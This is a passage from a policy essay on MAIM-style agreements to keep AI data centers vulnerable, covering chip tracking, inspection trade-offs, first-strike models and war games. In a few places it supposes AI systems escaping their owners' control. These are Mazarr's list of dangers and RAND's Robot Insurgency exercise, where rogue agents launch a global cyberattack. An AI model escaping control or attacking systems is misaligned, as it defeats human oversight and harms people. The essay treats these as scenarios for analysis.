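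The sea is a less promising hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules on the seabed, each larger than any shown to work. An operator could manage power and cooling, but not repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training a model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many common faults need a technician to fix them in person.

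Once an underwater site was running, it would rarely show heat at the surface, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it. The site would be easiest to detect during construction, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider mines and ordinary-looking industrial buildings much easier places to hide chips.

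Counting chips can put an upper limit on what a government could be hiding, even if some buildings are never found. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a known owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained. That would be a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden site, but a high one, because a million chips as powerful as H100s in one place would nearly match Colossus 2.

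Inspectors would have to account for 99.5 percent of the world's chips to rule out a hidden site of 100,000 by counting alone, and 99.95 percent to rule out one of 10,000. The owners of 78 percent are known, which is far short of either figure, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is.

New chips are much easier to track than those already sold because so few factories make them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a registry that tracks each chip from production to destruction is feasible in the near term. If it recorded every new chip, governments would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. But Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance.

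A registry would be especially useful against dispersed projects because, as Rahman points out, they need more chips than a single large site to do the same work. Rahman also discusses a way to check a chip's location remotely, in which a trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the computer. If many chips stopped replying, inspectors would know something was wrong.

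The timing cannot show whether a chip is in a warehouse or under a mountain. Chips on an isolated network could not be timed, so inspectors would have to count them in person.

### When inspection helps an attacker

To prove that no hidden site exists, inspectors might have to look inside military bases, mines and factories that have nothing to do with AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of access is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states can't make a deal that depends on inspection.

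In their mathematical model of bargaining, an agreement has to give the inspecting state at least as much as it could get by using what it has learned to attack, and the inspected state at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Suppose peace is worth 100 points, to be divided between the two states. If attacking is worth 40 to the inspecting state and arming is worth 45 to the inspected state, there are 15 points to spare and a deal is possible. If closer inspection raises the value of an attack from 40 to 60, the alternatives add up to 105, and no division of 100 points can satisfy both states.

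Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction convinced other governments that Iraq was hiding weapons and contributed to the American invasion in 2003. By contrast, the naval powers of 1922 could limit battleships without inspections because spies could count ships under construction.

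Even a small difference over inspections can be hard to settle. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

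Coe and Vaynman's objection seems weaker for an agreement meant to keep data centers vulnerable. A government that has promised to leave a data center open to attack loses little when inspectors learn the site's coordinates or the thickness of its roof, because the agreement is supposed to give the rival this knowledge. Checks on roofs, basements and power lines should therefore be easier to accept than the inspections in most arms control agreements.

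But the rival could still use what it knows. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a promise to stay exposed raises the value of an attack by design, which leaves less room for a deal. The promise is tolerable only if something else, such as fear of nuclear war, makes attacking unattractive. Coe and Vaynman also stress that inspectors may learn other secrets kept in the same place, which at a data center include model weights, research methods and military work. Inspectors could check the basement without learning any of these, but inspecting the models might reveal all three. AI Frontiers adds that a government watching a rival's progress toward superintelligence could easily use the same access to copy that progress.

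Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely mixed. Inspectors would need to see a lot, much of it secret. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that arms control for superintelligence could work even if the balance between openness and secrecy is less than ideal. Better technology might help if it let inspectors check a model's work without seeing it. Daley is less hopeful, because AI that is better at spotting violations would also be better at inferring secrets from the same records.

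### Limiting capabilities instead

If two governments could count nearly every chip and rule out large hidden sites, they would have solved the hardest part of verifying a limit on AI itself. They might then prefer to ban the dangerous projects rather than keep them easy to destroy, because limiting AI directly could prevent a crisis instead of only giving a rival a way to act during one. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to steer or slow AI as to halt it. Barnett and Scher observe that a sabotage regime with good monitoring and limits on infrastructure would come to resemble an international system for stopping AI development.

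The remaining steps are large. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, whereas checks on exposure might need only a few visits a year. Governments would also have to agree on what to ban and give up some of the benefits. A country that expected to win the race would resist, but it would also have reason to resist a limit on protection. Tools for checking models are unfinished, while governments could start declaring and photographing data centers almost immediately.

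Daley examines a compromise in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not limit the results. This would help each country judge when the other's project had become dangerous. It would require more access than checking roofs but less political agreement than a ban. It would work only if neither country believed that a short lead could bring lasting dominance, but that belief is the main reason to want the other's data centers exposed.

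A limit on protection could also support a limit on capabilities. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would move all large groups of chips into monitored facilities and allow members to disrupt a project that breaks the rules. The threat of disruption would be weak if those facilities were in bunkers. A ban on burying them would be a small addition to such a treaty and easier to check than most of its other terms.

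## Whether exposed AI sites would invite a first strike

An agreement to keep AI sites vulnerable might be dangerous even if inspectors could check it perfectly, because the exposed sites would be tempting targets. A government has less reason to race for dominance if its rival can stop the project at any time, but the rival may also be quicker to attack a site it can easily destroy. Supporters and critics of such agreements disagree largely about which effect would be stronger.

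### Two reasons to strike first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a homeowner who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, the homeowner may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either could fire in what feels like self-defense. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A small temptation to strike first can grow as each side takes the other's temptation into account.

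Suppose that in a crisis, a country would lose 30 points by striking first and 80 by being struck first. If it sees a 40 percent chance that its rival will attack, it expects to lose 32 points by waiting, so striking is slightly better. The rival can work this out, which gives it more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself. Striking first becomes the better choice once the chance of attack exceeds 37.5 percent. If the country would lose only 40 points by being struck first, because most of its weapons would survive, that threshold would rise to 75 percent.

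An attack on AI data centers is closer to the second case, because the victim could still hit the attacker's AI sites the next day. If both countries' sites were exposed, each could lose them no matter who fired first. Exposed data centers should therefore cause less of the fear Schelling described than exposed missiles, which the 1972 bargain let both sides protect. The exception would be a country that ran its cyber weapons or military planning on the same data centers, since an attack would take away some of its ability to respond.

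The other reason to strike first applies over months or years. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot commit itself to restraint.

Suppose two equally strong countries are dividing 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by going to war. Each expects 40 points from fighting, so both prefer an even split. But if one country will soon have only a 10 percent chance of winning, it could expect nothing from a later war, and its rival could then take almost everything. The rival would promise today to keep the even split, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. The declining country therefore does better to fight now for an expected 40 points, although both countries would be better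 off if the promise were believable.

A country close to superintelligence would have the same difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such an AI only peacefully. Leaving the data centers exposed would help for a while, because the rival could enforce the promise by sabotaging them. But once a country had gained overwhelming power, it could break its promise to stay vulnerable as easily as any other promise.

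### When a strike looks worthwhile

A simple model combines these considerations. A government strikes if

p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival's project becomes decisive, s is the chance that a strike stops it, L is the loss that the government would avoid and C is the cost of striking. Let L be 100 points and C be 20, which could stand for a one-in-five risk of a nuclear war as bad as losing the race. If the site is exposed and s is 0.9, the government strikes once p passes about 0.22. If the site is hardened and s is 0.3, it holds back until p passes about 0.67.

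The result depends heavily on the cost of striking:

| Cost of striking (C) | Strikes an exposed site once p passes | Strikes a hardened site once p passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.56 | Never |
| 95 | Never | Never |

Hardening does little to prevent attacks that take very few resources, because a government might try them even with a tiny chance of success, as Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A deniable cyberattack might be one example. At the other extreme, a government that was nearly certain that bombing would lead to nuclear war would not bomb even an exposed site. In that case, leaving the site exposed would do no harm, but it would not deter anyone either.

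Exposure also makes racing less attractive to a government that expects a strike. For example, if the prize for winning is worth 100 points and an exposed project has a 10 percent chance of surviving, the prize's expected value is 10 points. With a hardened site, the chance of surviving is 70 percent and the expected value is 70 points. If the resources needed to race were worth 15 points, the government would race only with a hardened site.

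A government may also be able to choose how far to push its project. With an exposed site, it could keep p just below 0.22 and expect about 22 points without provoking a strike, compared with 10 from an all-out effort. With a hardened site, it would expect about 67 points from stopping just short of the threshold and 70 from an all-out effort, so it would have little reason to stop. In the model, only the exposed site produces the restraint that MAIM is supposed to create.

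Other models of the race give mixed support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also uses that game to study the decision to race.

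*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Exposed data centers would be more useful in that situation, because a country would risk less by holding back if it could still stop a rival that cheated. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would want to race even if it trusted its rival to hold back, so only the threat of sabotage could restrain it.

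### Striking now or waiting

The model so far treats the decision as a single moment, but a government can also wait for better intelligence. Suppose it now puts p at 0.4. In a year it will know more, and it is equally likely to find that p is 0.8 or zero. The table shows the value of each choice in points, after subtracting the cost of any strike:

| | Strike now | Wait a year, then strike only if worthwhile |
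|---|---|---|
| The site stays exposed | 16 | 26 |
| The owner hardens the site within the year | 16 | 2 |

If the site stays exposed, the government does better to wait, because half the time it learns that it does not need to attack. If the owner is about to harden the site, the government attacks immediately, even though its evidence and fears are the same. Israeli leaders described this danger as Fordow's "zone of immunity."

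An agreement against hardening would therefore help most by giving both sides time. It would make an attack easier at any given moment but remove one reason to attack before the facts were clear. A site that was already hardened would not create this pressure to attack early, so the most dangerous period is during construction. This danger counts against recommending that a country start hardening in the middle of a race.

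A government gains less by waiting if the project might finish before it strikes. In this example, it would still strike an exposed site immediately if it saw more than about a 38 percent chance that a decisive project would be finished before the year ended. A promise to leave data centers exposed cannot delay a strike for long if AI can go from harmless to decisive in a few months.

### A hair trigger

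All these thresholds assume that a government can estimate p, and critics of MAIM doubt that it could even recognize a red line. If a project has a 15 percent chance of becoming decisive but a nervous intelligence agency reports 30 percent, the government would mistakenly attack an exposed site but not a hardened one.

Governments do make errors of this kind. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026). An estimate of what a rival's next model will be able to do is much harder to correct in time than a claim about a ship's cargo, which sailors can inspect.

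Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) made misperception a central objection to MAIM. They expected each side to watch the other's projects with near-paranoid intensity, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought the threat of sabotage might not deter, because a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as by continuing and being sabotaged.

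Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the race to superintelligence creates the danger, with or without MAIM. If governments cannot see what their rivals are doing and fear a sudden breakthrough, some will consider attacking early, regardless of their announced doctrine. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, agreed steps of escalation, inspections and continuing talks would make these pressures more manageable, whereas a race conducted in secret and at heavily hardened sites would cause panic. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, and describe it as self-defense against a bid for total power.

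The reply is convincing about where the fear comes from but less so about exposure, because an agreement not to harden would keep s high for years when it might otherwise have fallen. The agreement would then be partly the cause of any mistaken attack that hardening would have discouraged. Its defenders have to show that discouraging racing and allowing governments to wait would prevent more attacks than the agreement would make possible.

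### What leaders believe about AI

Some scholars think p and L are both much lower than the model assumes. Fearon himself, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a highly capable AI would not free a country from nuclear deterrence. A threatened state could isolate its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans by physical coin flips that no AI could predict, or smuggle small nuclear devices past a perfect missile defense. An attacker could never test in advance whether a disarming strike would work. A government that accepted this argument and lowered its estimate of L from 100 to 40 would strike an exposed site only if p exceeded 0.56, and would never strike a hardened one.

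CNAS reaches a similar conclusion about power more broadly, arguing in an August study that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. Delaney, by contrast, gives a 70 percent estimate for Chinese fear of an American superintelligence.

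Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments act on what their leaders believe about it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make such an attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI (2025) concluded from their work that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, explaining the technology to policymakers could be dangerous, but so could leaving them uninformed. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military value of AGI, but he acknowledges that Washington has little control over this because AI companies attract investment by overselling it.

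Kreps thinks the riskiest period is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when neither side knows what the other has. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Such a race would shorten the period in which mistakes are likely, but it would also leave less time to correct them.

### Retaliation against the attacker's AI sites

A government considering a strike also has to consider that its own data centers could be struck in return. Mueller doubts that this threat would be enough to deter an attack, because a country losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". The country with less compute has less to lose from such an exchange.

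Suppose that the leader's AI sites are worth 50 points to it and the follower's are worth 10. Retaliation succeeds 90 percent of the time against exposed sites and 30 percent of the time against hardened ones. Adding the expected loss to the original cost of 20 gives these thresholds for attacking an exposed site:

| Attacker | Expected loss from retaliation | Total cost | Strikes once p passes |
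|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, with exposed sites | 9 | 29 | 0.32 |
| Leader, with exposed sites | 45 | 65 | 0.72 |
| Leader, with hardened sites | 15 | 35 | 0.39 |

If both sides' sites are exposed, the threat of retaliation restrains the leader far more than the follower. If only the leader hardens its sites, it becomes much freer to attack. China could therefore see American bunkers as preparation for a strike on its own data centers, even if Washington built them only for defense. Missile defenses raised similar suspicions during the Cold War. Mueller concludes that a threat to punish an attack would have to go well beyond the attacker's AI projects, which would make that threat harder to believe after small or deniable sabotage.

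Mueller also considers exposure as a way to reassure a rival. This works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to punish bad behavior, and the American AI industry may be too large and have too many backups for China to believe that. The government would also have to persuade several private companies to stay vulnerable. Mueller warns that a country "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure", and he recommends minimizing weaknesses that might invite an attack.

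### Mazarr's alternative

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed a strategy that is nearly the reverse of agreed vulnerability. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks its discoveries will take years to test and turn into products. No single moment would then give one country complete control. He is more worried about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or a model that escapes its owner's control, and bombing a rival's data centers would do little about most of them.

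His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against shared dangers, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested an intention to dominate.
- The United States would gather much more intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, on models that might escape control, and on who was responsible for any attack.
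- It would keep investing in AI and its uses so that it never fell decisively behind and never felt desperate.
- It would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure. More broadly, it would strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and prepare the public to cope with disruption.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which relied on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. He wants the United States to keep enough means of retaliation that nobody could expect to get away with attacking its AI projects.

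The promise not to attack is the weakest part, because it has the problem that Fearon described. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats promises as a starting point for other measures. His second and fourth parts are also in tension, because if both countries hid and scattered their compute, each would find it harder to gather the intelligence that is supposed to reassure it.

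Mazarr's forecast matters more than any of these details. If progress is gradual and leaders know it, p stays low and even exposed sites are fairly safe. Hardening is most useful in case leaders wrongly believe that a decisive breakthrough is near, but those leaders would also be the most frightened by a rival's new bunkers.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller published their AGI Rideout strategy in April 2026. Its goal is for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterward. They are not trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Half of the strategy is protecting the AI industry, and the other half is developing ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

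In the model, protecting American sites lowers the chance that a Chinese strike would succeed, while countering Chinese weapons reduces what the United States would lose if China got ahead. If that loss, L, fell from 100 to 50, the United States would not strike an exposed Chinese site until p passed 0.44 instead of 0.22. Countermeasures are easier to reconcile with agreed vulnerability than site protection is, since a country could prepare them while leaving its data centers exposed. However, very good countermeasures might worry China, which could see them as part of an American bid for dominance.

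According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique on a blog, the Rideout strategy calls for a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous applications. Both would coordinate with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The critic doubts Frelinger and Mueller's claim that the whole strategy is relatively cheap, because dispersal, redundancy and new agencies would be expensive.

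The critic also accuses Frelinger and Mueller of inconsistency, because they think governments cannot reliably tell when a rival is nearing AGI but expect a new agency to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. This seems only partly fair, since a new weapon usually has to go through testing and production, which gives spies more to find than a gradual improvement in a model. The objection is stronger if AI can improve itself very fast, because a country might then survive every attack on its data centers and still fall too far behind to catch up.

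The critic also objects that Beijing could take the construction Frelinger and Mueller expect to calm a rival as preparation for a breakout. Mueller has argued that protecting AI sites gives a country little offensive power. That is true of a data center that serves banks and hospitals, but protecting one where a country would build a decisive weapon also protects the weapon, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat the construction as hostile. Inspectors who could distinguish the two kinds of data center would do more to settle this argument than hardening would.

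### War games

Several groups have used games to study how people might behave in such a race. In Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. Teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They based their conclusions on what facilitators saw in 43 games. This is some evidence that p × L can look large enough to justify an attack, at least to players who have spent hours imagining what the AI could do.

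In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the model, in which a higher L makes a strike more attractive. But the participants brought their own beliefs to the exercise, and those who already favored aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage.

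RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. In it, participants had to advise the president on how to respond after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the exercise found that identifying who was responsible was a central need, because it shaped how other countries would respond. In a real crisis, a government might blame a rival for damage that an AI had done on its own, and an exposed data center would then be an easy target for retaliation against the wrong country.

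In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes for MIRI, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them, which suggests a value for s below the model's 0.9. If s were 0.5 even for an exposed site, the threshold for a strike would rise from 0.22 to 0.4, but an all-out race under attack would be worth 50 points instead of 10. Exposure would then provoke fewer attacks but also do less to prevent racing.

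Such war games are a weak basis for predictions. League and Dawson (2026) ran one in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they found that most games described as analytic have few runs, many uncontrolled variables and too few baselines for comparison. Players' backgrounds and the people who judge the moves can also affect the outcome, and players don't face the real consequences of starting a war.

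A larger experiment studied cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Its 580 players, in 115 teams, faced the same two crises, and the experimenters changed only each team's cyber vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit the other side's. Fear about their own vulnerabilities did not push players toward using nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their ability to exploit the enemy's systems was more dangerous, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. If the same holds for AI, a government that overestimates its power to disable a rival's data centers may threaten peace more than one that worries about its own.

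None of these games appears to have tested the effect of exposure. An experiment could give many teams the same AI crisis and change only whether the rival's data centers were exposed, already hardened or a few months from completion underground. CNAS recommends an exercise on stopping China, which could include those three cases. The exercise would need Chinese players, or people who know Chinese decision-making well, to learn whether Beijing would see exposed American sites as reassuring or as an opportunity to strike.
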